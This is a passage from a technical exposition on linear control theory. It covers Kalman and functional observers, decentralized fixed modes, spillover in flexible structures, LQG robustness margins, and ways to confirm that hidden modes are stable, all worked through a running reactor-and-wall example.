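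The *Kalman filter* does the same for the observer. It assumes that random disturbances with covariance $W$ hit the state at each step and that noise with covariance $V$ hits the readings, and it picks the gains that minimize the mean squared error. The covariance $\Sigma$ of the one-step prediction error solves

$$\Sigma = A\bigl[\Sigma - \Sigma C^{\mathsf T}(V + C\Sigma C^{\mathsf T})^{-1}C\Sigma\bigr]A^{\mathsf T} + W, \qquad F = A\Sigma C^{\mathsf T}(V + C\Sigma C^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

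This is the regulator's equation with $A$ transposed, $C^{\mathsf T}$ in place of $B$, and the noise covariances in place of the weights, so the same theorem applies. Every unstable mode must affect the readings, because otherwise its error grows without limit and no finite $\Sigma$ exists. The assumed disturbances must also reach every unstable mode. If they don't, the filter can underestimate its error and fail to correct it. Suppose a designer assumes that nothing disturbs the reaction and that its starting value is known exactly. Then $\Sigma$ and the gain stay at zero, so the observer makes no correction from the thermometer readings while a real error of 0.01 grows by a fifth at each step.

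Only two of these requirements are properties of the system itself. Every unstable mode must be observable in the measurements and controllable through the inputs. The designer chooses the penalty weights and the noise model, and can always make them cover every unstable mode. When the noise is Gaussian, the optimal filter and the optimal regulator together give the best correction possible from the measurements.

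If independent disturbances with variance $w$ act on the wall at each step, even the optimal filter cannot bring the steady-state variance of the error in $h$ below $w/(1 - 0.81)$, about 5.3 times $w$.

Hager and Horowitz's application also needed the weaker conditions. The noise in a gyroscope's output often has a spectrum that rises toward low frequencies, and they modelled it as the sum of a continuous range of decaying processes, each with its own time constant. The equivalent control problem is not controllable, but it is stabilizable without feedback because every process decays at least as fast as the slowest one.

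### Estimating only what the feedback uses

The feedback $u = -0.7\,\hat x_1$ uses one number, so an observer that also estimates $x_2$ does unnecessary work. A *functional observer* estimates only chosen combinations of the state, $z = Lx$. In the example a single equation is enough:

$$w(t+1) = 0.2\,w(t) - 0.3\,x_2(t) + u(t), \qquad \hat x_1(t) = w(t) + x_2(t)$$

Its error shrinks by a factor of 0.2 per step. Because it uses the current reading, its error at step 1 in the run above would be 0.2, compared with 1.2 for the two-variable observer.

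The combination $Lx$ can be worked out from the inputs and readings if and only if adding the rows of $L$ to the stacked matrix $\mathcal O$ of $C, CA, CA^2, \dots$ leaves the rank unchanged:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\mathcal O\\ L\end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\,\mathcal O$$

This property is *functional observability*. In the example, $\mathcal O$ has rank 2. Adding the row for $x_1$, (1, 0, 0), keeps the rank at 2, and adding the row for $h$, (0, 0, 1), raises it to 3. If a system is detectable and stabilizable, some stabilizing feedback meets this condition, because feedback from the reachable and observable part alone is enough.

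The rank condition guarantees that an observer exists but doesn't give its size. The estimated quantities, the current reading and the next reading must together determine the value of $Lx$ one step ahead. If they don't, the designer has to estimate additional quantities until they do. Luenberger introduced such observers but gave no general conditions for their existence. Mohamed Darouach (2000) found the conditions for the case where nothing has to be added. Fernando (2026), in *A Minimum-Order Functional Observer Beyond the Darouach and Luenberger Constructions*, treats the cases in between, where the smallest observer has more variables than there are wanted quantities but fewer than there are unmeasured directions. The choice of additional quantities matters. In Fernando's closing example, a system that is not observable, one set of the smallest size fails and another of the same size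 works.

Fernando also notes that the conditions relax if the designer only needs the error to die out, at any rate. The rank condition on the observer's factors then has to hold only for factors that don't decay, which is detectability applied to a single quantity. The variable $h$ meets this weaker condition, with an error that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step. *Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (Fernando, 2026) gives Hautus-style tests for functional observability, detectability, controllability and stabilizability, and a generalized separation principle that contains the classical one as a special case.

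### Functional observers in large networks

Rank calculations become slow and numerically unreliable in systems with thousands of variables. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, replaced them with a condition on a graph. Each state variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. The wanted variables (targets) can be estimated if two things hold:

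- From every target, a path of arrows leads to some variable with a sensor.
- No target belongs to a minimal *dilation*, which is a set of variables that together feed into fewer variables and sensors than the set has members. If every target appears in its own equation, this holds automatically.

In the example, an arrow runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$, where the thermometer is, and the only arrow from $h$ leads back to itself. The graph condition doesn't depend on the coefficients, so it holds for all systems with the same arrows, except for a set of coincidental coefficient values that has probability zero. For the same reason, it can't be used to tell whether a variable without a path to a sensor decays or grows. For instance, changing the factor of $h$ from 0.9 to 1.1 doesn't change the graph. A network can therefore be undetectable even when every target is estimated well.

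In the metabolic networks that Montanari and colleagues analysed, full observability requires sensors on 8 to 16 percent of all metabolites. If only 1 percent of the metabolites are targets, sensors on 0.17 to 0.24 percent are enough. Finding the smallest set of sensors is computationally hard, so they added the most useful sensor at each step, which comes provably close to the minimum. Their procedure for designing the observer takes time that grows at worst as $n^{2.5}$ in the number of variables $n$, compared with $n^4$ for the earlier procedure.

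They tested the method on a simulated power grid, a standard benchmark with 118 buses (connection points) and 54 generators. Sensors at 18 buses measured the voltage phase. During a small disturbance, a simulated attacker replaced one sensor's data with data from a neighbouring bus. For each disturbance, 100 functional observers, each using half of the sensors, estimated what the suspect sensor should have been reading. After about a quarter of a second, the mismatch between data and estimates clearly separated attacked runs from normal ones. The method needs many observers because it detects attacks statistically, and with many sensors, designing functional observers took up to a hundred times less computing time than designing full ones. The test favoured the method in one respect, since each observer had the correct phase until the disturbance began.

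In the epidemic test, the system as a whole is unobservable. The model divides the population of each US city into susceptible, infected, recovered and dead, and connects the cities by air traffic. The observer estimated the number of infected people in each of 15 cities from the death counts in four others. The simulated outbreak began with 1,000 infections in Miami, but the observer started from the false assumption of a single infection in a randomly chosen city. Over 100 runs, it predicted when infections would peak in each target city much more accurately than a simulation that started from the same assumption but received no data. Because the data came from the model used to build the observer, the test shows recovery from a wrong starting point but not from a wrong model. Montanari and colleagues list as an open problem how well functional observers perform under bounded model and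 measurement errors.

The duality between observability and controllability breaks down when only part of a system's state matters. Suppose one input pushes two variables $a$ and $b$ equally. It can bring $a$ to its target if the final value of $b$ doesn't matter. But a sensor that reads only $a + b$ doesn't give the value of $a$ unless something else distinguishes it from $b$. Estimating a target variable is therefore more demanding than steering it.

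### When one party sees and another acts

So far, a single corrector has received every reading and set every input. In many systems, several parties each have their own instruments and controls. The system as a whole can then pass both checks even if no correction is possible.

Suppose the first party reads the thermometer and runs a heater on the wall, which acts on $h$. The second party controls the valve that acts on $x_1$ but can measure only the valve's position. The parties don't communicate. Between them, they measure the growing mode and can act on it. But the input $u(t)$ in $x_1(t+1) = 1.2\,x_1(t) + u(t)$ contains no information about $x_1$. The heater affects only $h$, which affects nothing else, so the parties cannot change the factor of 1.2.

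Wang and Davison introduced the general concept of a *decentralized fixed mode* in 1973. It is a mode that keeps its factor for every choice of constant gains in which each party's inputs depend only on its own readings. Alavian and Rotkowitz (2017), in *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures*, summarize the two results of the 1973 paper. Rules with memory, such as observers, can't move a fixed mode either, but they can bring every other mode as close as desired to any chosen factor (complex ones in conjugate pairs). Linear rules that don't change over time can therefore stabilize a divided system if and only if all its fixed modes decay, a condition that *Network Coding meets Decentralized Control* (2013) states for discrete time.

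Wang and Davison's 1973 proof had a gap. They showed that giving one party a memory doesn't remove any fixed mode, and that one other mode can be moved, but they claimed the general versions of both results without the induction needed to prove them. Alavian and Rotkowitz supplied that induction, which they call nontrivial, and extended the results to any pattern of who receives which reading. If every party receives every reading, the fixed modes are exactly those that are uncontrollable or unobservable, so the Hautus test is the special case of complete sharing.

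The definition refers to infinitely many gains, but Brian Anderson and colleagues reduced it to a finite check, which *A Class of LTI Distributed Observers for LTI Plants* (2014) also uses. Split the parties into two groups, $J$ and the rest, and take the inputs of $J$ and the readings of the rest. The factor $\lambda$ belongs to a fixed mode if and only if, for at least one split,

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\lambda I - A & B_J\\ C_{\text{rest}} & 0\end{bmatrix} < n$$

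The test reduces to the ordinary control check when $J$ contains every party and to the ordinary sensor check when $J$ is empty. In the example, let $J$ contain only the first party. Its heater adds the column (0, 0, 1), and the second party's gauge adds nothing. At the eigenvalue 1.2, the first row of the matrix is all zeros, so the rank is 2 instead of the required 3.

A telephone line between the parties would solve the problem, but they can also pass information through the system itself. Suppose the heater still warms the wall but the reaction no longer does, and the second party's gauge now shows $h$. At each step, the first party uses its last two readings to work out what $x_1$ was one step earlier, and sets the heater to that value. One step later, the second party recovers the heater setting by comparing successive values of $h$ and subtracting the wall's natural decay. It also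 knows its own recent inputs, so it can calculate the present value of $x_1$ exactly and apply $u = -0.7\,x_1$. The reaction then settles, and so do the heater and the wall. Constant gains could not achieve this, because both parties need to remember past readings. They must also agree beforehand on what the heater settings mean, so someone has to design the two rules together even though the parties never communicate directly.

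## Checking what the hidden stable part can still do

Detectability allows part of a system to stay hidden as long as that part dies out when nothing disturbs it. In a running system, the correction usually disturbs the hidden part, which may then affect the rest of the system. Even a hidden part that never affects the rest can swing widely before it settles, or settle too slowly to be useful. The Hautus test for detectability reveals none of this because it checks only modes whose factor is at least 1.

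### A hidden part that pushes back

In the example, heat passes from the reaction to the wall but never the other way. Now let the wall return a fraction $e$ of its deviation $h$ to the reaction, and let the corrector read $x_1$ directly and apply $u = -0.7\,x_1$. Its model leaves the wall out and predicts that the reaction halves at each step. What actually happens is

$$x_1(t+1) = 0.5\,x_1(t) + e\,h(t), \qquad h(t+1) = 0.5\,x_1(t) + 0.9\,h(t)$$

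and the factors of this pair are the roots of

$$(z - 0.5)(z - 0.9) - 0.5\,e = 0$$

When $e = 0$, the roots are 0.5 and 0.9. As $e$ grows, the larger root rises and reaches 1 when $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5\,e$, so $e = 0.1$. The loop is therefore stable only while $e$ is below 0.1, even though the corrected reaction and the wall are each stable on their own.

At $e = 0.2$ the larger factor is 1.07. If the reaction starts one unit too high and the wall starts at zero, $x_1$ falls to 0.32 by step 3, then rises and passes its starting value at step 21. The correction would therefore appear to work if judged only by its first few steps.

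The system passes every test in the earlier sections. With any nonzero $e$, the wall affects $x_1$, so the system is observable as well as controllable, and a corrector with $h$ in its model could stabilize it. The corrector here fails because its model omits $h$, so the wall is hidden from it even though the wall affects the readings.

### The small-gain condition

Tracing a push around the loop also gives the threshold of 0.1. A constant push of 1 on the corrected reaction makes $x_1$ settle at 2, and a constant $x_1$ of 1 makes $h$ settle at 5. A push therefore returns multiplied by $2 \times 5 \times e = 10e$, and it sustains itself once $e$ reaches 0.1.

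Constant signals happen to be the worst case here. In general, engineers use the *peak gain*, the largest amplification of a steady signal of any rhythm, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$. The small-gain condition requires the peak gains around a loop of stable parts to multiply to less than 1. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2025), in *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability*, who apply the condition to controllers learned from data, treat the whole stable part of a system as a modelling error. They call the modelled unstable part $F$, the controller $K$ and the neglected stable part $\Delta$, which receives the same inputs as $F$ and adds to the same readings. The loop is stable for every stable $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \gamma$ if and only if

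$$\bigl\|K\,(I - FK)^{-1}\bigr\|_\infty < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The condition guarantees stability for every neglected part of the permitted size, so a particular neglected part can break it without making the loop unstable. If the wall in the example cooled the reaction when it was hot, $e$ would be negative, and the loop would stay stable down to $e = -1.1$, where the product of the gains is 11. But if only the size of the neglected part is known, its sign may be unfavourable. As Zhang and colleagues point out, if no controller meets the condition, then for any controller there is a stable $\Delta$ of the permitted size that makes the loop unstable, however accurately $F$ is known.

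A stronger correction helps only up to a point. With $u = -1.2\,x_1$, the reaction's own factor is zero, its peak gain falls from 2 to 1, and the tolerated $e$ doubles to 0.2. No rule can bring the peak gain below 1, because a push on $x_1$ appears there in full before any correction can respond. If the neglected part's gain could exceed 1, some of its modes can be moved into the model to shrink $\Delta$.

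Slow modes are usually the ones to move first. If the wall's factor were 0.99 instead of 0.9, a constant $x_1$ of 1 would make $h$ settle at 50, and under the original rule the loop would tolerate only $e < 0.01$.

### Spillover in flexible structures

Engineers cannot include every vibration mode of a large flexible structure in the controller's model. Balas (1981), in *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, studied a proposed satellite that would collect solar energy in orbit and beam it to Earth as microwaves. In theory such a structure has infinitely many vibration modes, many of them slow and with very little damping. The more modes the onboard computer tracks, the longer it takes to compute each command, and a late command can make the vibration worse. The controller must therefore use a model with only a few modes.

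The modes left out of the controller's model still affect the sensors, which Balas called *observation spillover*. The actuators also excite these modes, which he called *control spillover*. Together, the two effects create a feedback loop around the omitted modes. *Feedback control of flexible systems* (Balas, 1978) had already shown that this loop can make such a structure unstable.

The example system can show this with one addition. Let the reaction's vessel have a vibration $r$ that flips sign at each step and loses 5 percent of its size. The valve excites it slightly, and the sensor picks up some of it:

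$$r(t+1) = -0.95\,r(t) + 0.3\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = x_1(t) + 0.3\,r(t)$$

The corrector treats the reading $y$ as $x_1$ and applies $u = -0.7\,y$. The factors of the pair become 0.53 and −1.04, so the vibration grows by about 4 percent per step and doubles every 17 steps. It would have died out without the correction. The small-gain condition predicts this failure. With this rule, it allows a peak gain from input to reading of at most 0.97, but the vibration's peak gain is $0.09/0.05 = 1.8$.

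Setting either 0.3 to zero breaks the feedback loop through the vibration. If the valve no longer excites the vibration, or the sensor no longer picks it up, the factors go back to 0.5 and −0.95. Chen (1982) gives the general result for a controller with an observer, which is that control spillover alone may degrade performance but cannot destabilize the system. This is why Balas suggested filtering the sensor signal. In the example, averaging each reading with the previous one is enough, because a vibration that flips sign at each step almost cancels in the average. With $u(t) = -0.35\,[y(t) + y(t-1)]$, the vibration's factor is −0.948, close to its natural −0.95, and the rest of the loop decays by a factor of about 0.56 per step, a little slower than the 0.5 in the original design.

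Selivanov and Fridman (2023) quantified control spillover alone in *Improved residual mode separation for finite-dimensional control of PDEs*. They simulated an aluminium beam, hinged at both ends, with one piezoelectric actuator to counter unknown disturbances. A controller designed for five modes was guaranteed to amplify disturbances by no more than about 6.97. When they included the sixth mode and left the controller unchanged, the beam stayed stable, but the guarantee failed because that mode's own amplification was higher.

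Their remedy is to treat the control as a disturbance on every mode left out of the model. They calculate how strongly it drives each of these modes, sum the results over infinitely many modes, and add the total to the penalty on control in the design, so the controller pushes less hard. The model then needed only 8 modes, compared with 32 for their earlier method. The remedy requires damping, because without it infinitely many vibrations never die out, and no controller built on finitely many modes can deal with them.

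Accounting for the left-out modes is harder when the controller uses only a few outputs, because those modes also affect the measurements that the observer uses (observation spillover). *Finite-dimensional output stabilization for a class of linear distributed parameter systems* (2021) uses a small-gain argument to calculate how many modes are enough for stability in this case. *Output-Feedback Control of the Semilinear Heat Equation via the $L^2$ Residue Separation* (2025) extends the summation over left-out modes to output feedback.

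Spacecraft have had this problem in flight. As Mariner 10 approached Venus, its structure interacted with its attitude control and set off an oscillation that used up control gas at a rate that would have ended the mission, according to NASA's *Spacecraft Structure Dynamical Interaction with Attitude Control* (1995). On 23 June 2011, during a routine 180-degree turn, the International Space Station's software wrongly declared that two thrusters had failed. *Unexpected Control Structure Interaction on International Space Station* (Gomez, Platonov and colleagues, 2017) traced the event to the attitude control system, which was firing thrusters in response to the structure's flexing as well as its rotation. The firings made the structure resonate, causing higher loads than predicted and added fatigue. The software had misclassified an effect of the hidden modes as a fault in the parts it monitored.

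### Thin margins

A design can also be fragile when its model includes every mode but has one wrong number. In the observer design of the previous section, where $u = -0.7\,\hat x_1$, suppose the valve is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. The input then no longer cancels out of the estimation error, which gains an extra term $(m-1)\,u$ at each step. The error and the state now affect each other, so the separation principle no longer holds.

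In the example, the corrected system is stable for $m$ between 0.54 and 1.79. If the corrector read $x_1$ directly, the same gain would work for $m$ between 0.29 and 3.14. Using the observer reduces the tolerance considerably, but still leaves a comfortable margin.

An optimal quadratic regulator that reads the whole state always tolerates an input half or twice as strong as assumed. In general, no such guarantee holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state, a combination known as LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control. Engineers knew the first result by the 1970s and hoped for a similar one for LQG, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that none exists.

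His counterexample has two variables that each grow by themselves. The control acts on one of them, and a noisy sensor reads the other. The system is controllable and observable, so it passes both checks with nothing hidden. If $q$ is the price of deviations and $\sigma$ the strength of the disturbances, the optimal design is unstable once

$$m \ge 1 + \frac{1}{\bigl(2 + \sqrt{4+q}\,\bigr)\bigl(2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}\,\bigr)}$$

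A valve 5.6 percent stronger than assumed destabilizes the system when $q = \sigma = 1$, and 0.01 percent is enough when both are 10,000. Doyle remarked that designers had been raising these two numbers, believing this made their systems less sensitive. He added that systems that are stable to begin with can have equally small margins, and concluded that designers must check the margins of each design.

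Doyle also suggested a fix, now called *loop transfer recovery*, which he then developed with Gunter Stein. The designer chooses the filter as if a fictitious disturbance entered through the control channel. In Doyle's example, with $q = 1$, raising the strength of this disturbance from 1 to a million moves the upper limit on $m$ from 1.08 to about 6. It also raises the filter gain from about 5 to above 1,000, which makes the estimate much more sensitive to sensor noise. The method is still in use, and *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) is a recent treatment. In 1989 Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis published a general procedure for $H_\infty$ control, which designs for a small peak gain from the start and so builds in the small-gain condition.

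Engineers at the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO also have to trade low noise against stability margin. Each LIGO detector has more than 300 controllers, and the noise they add limits its sensitivity at low frequencies. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) calculated the LQG design for one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned. It reaches the lowest possible noise, but designs of this kind are so close to instability that a small error in the model can make them unstable. A mixed LQG and $H_\infty$ design is somewhat noisier but has margins similar to those of hand-tuned controllers.

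Robust design also has limits, because some systems lack robustness under any controller, as Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. They also rebuilt Doyle's example in discrete time, with the input's strength unknown and estimated from data. Here $\sigma$ is both the weight on inputs in the control objective and the variance of the sensor noise. Dividing $\sigma$ by 100 makes the performance loss from a given error in the estimated strength about 1,000 times larger. A comparable measure for the regulator or the filter alone rises only tenfold, so most of the fragility comes from combining the two. The resulting bound on performance holds for any method that turns a fixed set of recorded data into a controller.

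### Growth before decay

Even with no feedback loop and an exact model, a stable hidden part can do harm on its way to zero. Consider two hidden variables that follow

$$\begin{bmatrix} a(t+1)\\ b(t+1)\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 10\\ 0 & 0.9\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} a(t)\\ b(t)\end{bmatrix}$$

Both factors are 0.9, exactly as they would be with a zero in place of the 10. If $b$ starts at 1 and $a$ at 0, then $b(t) = 0.9^t$ and $a(t) = 10\,t \times 0.9^{\,t-1}$, which multiplies a rising term by a shrinking one:

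| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 25 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 10 | 18 | 24.3 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 19.9 | 0.9 |

The disturbance grows to almost 39 times its original size at steps 9 and 10 and does not fall below 1 again until step 63. If a pipe bursts or a breaker trips when $a$ reaches 20, it does so at step 3. The theorem's guarantee that $a$ goes to zero still holds for the equations, but after step 3 the equations no longer describe the equipment.

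Bounds on a stable part usually include a constant to allow for this growth. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that after $t$ steps the stable part has multiplied a disturbance by at most $L\left(\frac{1+|\lambda|}{2}\right)^t$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue of largest magnitude. For the pair above, this is $L \times 0.95^t$, and $L$ must be about 76. The eigenvalue determines the 0.95 but gives no information about $L$.

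Peak growth determines the largest disturbance a system can take. If the limit is 20 and the peak growth is 38.7, $b$ may start no higher than 0.52. The test has to start from the worst direction, because a disturbance of 1 in $a$ alone shrinks by a tenth at each step and would not reveal the problem.

### Waiting for slow modes

For a single mode with factor $\lambda$, a disturbance of size $D$ falls to a harmless size $H$ after

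$$t = \frac{\ln(D/H)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

steps. The table gives the waiting times, with the last column assuming one step per minute.

| Factor | Steps to halve | Steps to fall to 1 percent | The same in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 7 minutes |
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 | 44 minutes |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 | 7.7 hours |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 | 3.2 days |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 46,050 | 32 days |

All five modes pass the test equally well. Whether they decay fast enough depends on how long the surroundings can tolerate the deviation, and someone who knows what the variable does has to supply that limit. If a disturbance starts at 100 times the harmless size and people can tolerate it for 30 steps, then by the formula $\lambda$ must be at most $0.01^{1/30}$, or about 0.86. The wall in the example has $\lambda = 0.9$, so its deviation decays too slowly.

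Some harm depends on total exposure rather than time above a threshold. A deviation that starts at $D$ and is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step sums to $D/(1-\lambda)$ over all steps, so a starting deviation of 10 adds up to 100 when $\lambda$ is 0.9 and to 1,000 when it is 0.99. A mode that is pushed by $D$ at every step settles at the same value. The waiting time holds only if there are no further pushes, so it doesn't apply to a hidden mode that receives small, regular ones. When $\lambda$ is 0.999, such a mode settles at 1,000 times the size of a single push.

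The formula also holds only for an uncoupled mode. With a factor of 0.9, a unit disturbance takes 44 steps to fall to 0.01 in a single mode and 112 steps in the coupled pair.

### What to measure before relying on a partial view

Three measurements cover these risks: how strongly the hidden part couples back, how far a disturbance grows before it decays, and how long it lasts. The coupled pair shows how much these measurements depend on one another. The first row of the table gives the fraction of $a$ that could return to $b$ before the pair became unstable.

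| Measurement | Compare it with | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling strength: return from $a$ to $b$ that the pair tolerates | the return that actually occurs | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Peak growth of a unit disturbance in $b$ | the nearest limit, divided by the largest expected disturbance | 39 | 370 |
| Decay time: steps until $a$ is below 1 for good | how long people or equipment can bear it | 63 | 908 |

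To measure coupling, an engineer can vary the input at a range of frequencies while the correction is running and record how much of it returns through paths that the model doesn't include. The range must cover both slow and fast frequencies. A slow test of the vibrating vessel above would have found almost nothing, because the vessel's response peaks when the input flips at every step. The same tests can also give the margin for error in the input strength. Finding the peak growth and decay time requires readings of the hidden variables, which can come from temporary sensors, a test rig or a trusted physical model.

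Of the three measurements, decay time is the one to check again as a system ages. If the hidden part loses some damping, its eigenvalue can move from 0.9 to 0.99 while the part remains stable. The last column shows the effect on the other two measurements.

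## Establishing that the hidden part is stable

All three measurements presuppose that the hidden part is stable to begin with, and the corrector's own readings can never confirm that. Take the example with the reaction on target and the wall 10 units too warm, and compare a wall whose factor is 0.9 with one whose factor is 1.1:

| Step | Thermometer, either wall | $h$, factor 0.9 | $h$, factor 1.1 |
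|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 26 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.2 | 67 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.4 | 174 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.06 | 1,067 |

Moving the valve doesn't help. Both versions give the same readings whatever pattern of pushes the corrector tries, and however long it tries them.

The same holds for every linear system. A system is detectable if and only if its unobservable block is stable (*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design*, 2020). That block is parts 2 and 4 of the Kalman decomposition, so replacing its factors with larger ones leaves every record of inputs and outputs unchanged. Adding one unmeasured variable that grows by a tenth at each step and does not affect the records makes even a system with no hidden part undetectable. So no record can confirm or refute detectability. Someone who gave the 1.1 wall a 5 percent chance beforehand should still give it 5 percent after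 a million readings.

The smallest model built from data that reproduces the readings leaves out the hidden part. It therefore passes both checks automatically, and applying the Hautus test to it gives no information about the wall.

Real walls leak a little heat towards thermometers, so a growing mode might eventually become detectable, but possibly too late. Suppose the thermometer picks up a thousandth of $h$ and can't resolve anything below 0.1. If $h$ starts at 10 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each step, it becomes noticeable at step 25, when it passes 100. A wall that cracks at $h = 50$ would already have cracked at step 17.

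Any reason for believing that a hidden part is stable must therefore come from something other than the outputs. There are four usual reasons, and each can fail in a different way.

### Design and physics

Most people would guess 0.9 because walls cool. To make this reasoning formal, we track a quantity that the hidden part stores, such as heat or energy, and show that it can only decrease. If the wall loses a tenth of its excess heat at each step and produces none, its factor must be 0.9, so nobody has to measure it. Friction similarly drains energy from machinery, and chemical breakdown reduces the amount of a substance in a tank.

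The stability argument has to cover every hidden mode, and friction often fails to damp some of them. In Chen's example of a mass held by two springs, friction never relieves the tension between the springs because nothing is moving.

A conservation law among the hidden states is a reason to expect the detectability test to fail, unless no disturbance can change the conserved quantity. Suppose two hidden tanks exchange a tenth of their contents at each step. The difference between their levels shrinks by a fifth per step, but the total never changes, which gives a mode with a factor of exactly 1. If someone adds a litre by mistake, the total stays a litre too high.

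The argument also depends on accounting for every source of heat inside. Suppose the insulation gives off heat as it warms, adding a fifth of the wall's excess at each step. The wall still loses a tenth of its excess to cooling, but its factor is now $1 - 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1$, so the excess grows.

Control theorists call the general property *dissipativity*, which means that each state can be assigned a stored quantity that never rises by more than the surroundings supply. This quantity can show that the hidden part is stable only if it gives positive weight to every hidden variable, because a quantity that ignores $h$ can satisfy the definition whatever the wall does. If the factor is 1.1, a quantity that includes $h^2$ with a positive weight can't satisfy the definition, because $h^2$ would rise by 21 percent per step with nothing supplied. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis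 and control* (2023) examines when recorded data are enough to verify dissipativity for an unknown system, but the records it uses include the state, so the hidden variables must have been measured.

### A temporary look inside

In the example, the engineers could determine whether the hidden part is stable by putting a sensor on the wall for two steps. With the reaction at rest, readings of 10 and then 9 mean a factor of 0.9, which is stable, and readings of 10 and then 11 mean a factor of 1.1, which is unstable. The engineers can then remove the sensor.

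The inspection works only if the hidden part is away from zero while the sensor is there, because a wall at its normal temperature stays there in both versions. In the example, the corrector can warm the wall through the reaction, since $h$ lies in the reachable part 2. The inputs cannot affect a hidden variable in part 4, so the inspectors must disturb it by some other means or wait for an accidental disturbance. If there are several hidden modes, they must disturb each one, because a test that excites only the decaying modes would miss any that don't decay.

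The inspection also has to last long enough. Suppose the wall sensor is accurate to 0.1 and the wall's value is multiplied by either 0.99 or 1.01 at each step. One step after a reading of 10, the value would be 9.9 or 10.1, and the error ranges touch. After ten steps it would be 9.0 or 11.0, a difference the sensor can easily detect.

The inspectors' findings hold for the period of the inspection. If they can also bound how fast the wall ages, they can calculate how much longer the findings will hold. For example, a factor that rises by at most 0.01 a year takes at least ten years to get from 0.9 to 1. Without such a bound, they can't calculate this and can only check whether the findings still hold by inspecting the wall again.

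### The pattern of connections

The graph of Montanari and colleagues usually can't show whether a hidden variable decays, but it can when the arrows among the hidden variables form no closed loop and no hidden variable has an arrow to itself. Every hidden factor is then zero, so any disturbance is gone after at most as many steps as there are hidden variables, whatever the coefficients are. A staged process that passes everything on at each step has this structure. The wall doesn't, because it retains heat, and neither does anything else that stores something.

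When hidden variables form a loop, stability depends on the strengths of the connections. Suppose a hidden variable $a$ feeds $b$ with weight 2, and $b$ feeds $a$ with weight 0.3. Their factors have size $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3}$, about 0.77, so the pair is stable. If the 0.3 becomes 0.6, the size rises to 1.10 and the pair is unstable. An analyst who has only rough upper limits on the sizes of the weights can still use a simple test. All factors are below 1 in size if the absolute weights arriving at each hidden variable add up to less than 1. Some stable systems fail this test, including the pair with weights 2 and 0.3.

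This kind of analysis fails when the drawing leaves out a connection. Suppose three hidden variables form a chain, each feeding the next with weight 2. With no loop, all factors are zero. An overlooked connection of weight 0.3 from the last variable back to the first gives factors of size 1.06. If the overlooked connection instead runs from the hidden part to the visible part, the hidden part is no longer hidden, and the small-gain condition is the relevant check.

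### Tests on recorded data

If someone has recorded the internal state for at least a while, exact tests can determine whether the record is good enough to confirm detectability. A record usually fits many models, so Eising and Trentelman (2020), in *Informativity of noisy data for structural properties of linear systems*, call the data *informative* for a property if every model that fits the data has it. The data can therefore confirm detectability without determining the model.

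Suppose $B$ and $C$ are known and $A$ is not. The engineers record the states $x(0), \dots, x(T)$ and the inputs. Let $X_-$ be the matrix whose columns are all the states except the last, $X_+$ the same for all except the first, and $U_-$ the inputs. Without noise, the data are informative for detectability if and only if two things hold:

- The columns of $X_-$ span every direction in which the sensors read zero.
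- For every $\lambda$ with $|\lambda| \ge 1$,

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} X_+ - BU_- - \lambda X_-\\ C X_-\end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank} X_-$$

In the example, the thermometer reads zero on any combination of $x_1$ and $h$, so the recorded states must cover both. Let the wall start at 10 with the reaction on target, and let the corrector give the valve one unit push at step 0 and none at step 1. Temporary sensors then record the states (0, 0, 10), (1, 0, 9) and (1.2, 1, 8.6). The first two cover $x_1$ and $h$. The matrix in the rank condition is

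$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1.2 - \lambda\\ 0 & 1\\ 9 - 10\lambda & 8.6 - 9\lambda\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank 2 for every $\lambda$ except 0.9, which is allowed because the rank condition applies only when $|\lambda| \ge 1$. With the other wall, the record is (0, 0, 10), (1, 0, 11) and (1.2, 1, 12.6), and the first column vanishes at $\lambda = 1.1$, so the system is not detectable. Because $x_2$ is zero in both snapshots that serve as starting points, the data don't determine how $x_2$ carries over from one step to the next, but three snapshots are still enough to decide detectability.

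If the wall had started at zero, the first two snapshots would be (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). They don't cover $h$, so the record is consistent with any factor for the wall, and the test is inconclusive.

In one of Eising and Trentelman's examples, the system has two variables, both of its factors are about 1.41 in size, and noise acts on one of the variables. Three snapshots leave three of the four entries of $A$ undetermined. They are still enough to confirm detectability, because the one entry they determine guarantees that any pattern with a zero reading has a factor of 0.

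The test assumes that the engineers know where noise can enter but puts no bound on its size. If noise can push on every state variable, no conclusion is possible however many samples they collect, because a large enough disturbance can make any model fit any record. The test also assumes that the sensor matrix $C$ is known. If $C$ is unknown too, then in the noise-free case the recorded states must cover all directions, not just the ones the sensors miss. The data then determine $A$ and $C$ uniquely, and the test amounts to the ordinary Hautus test on the resulting model.

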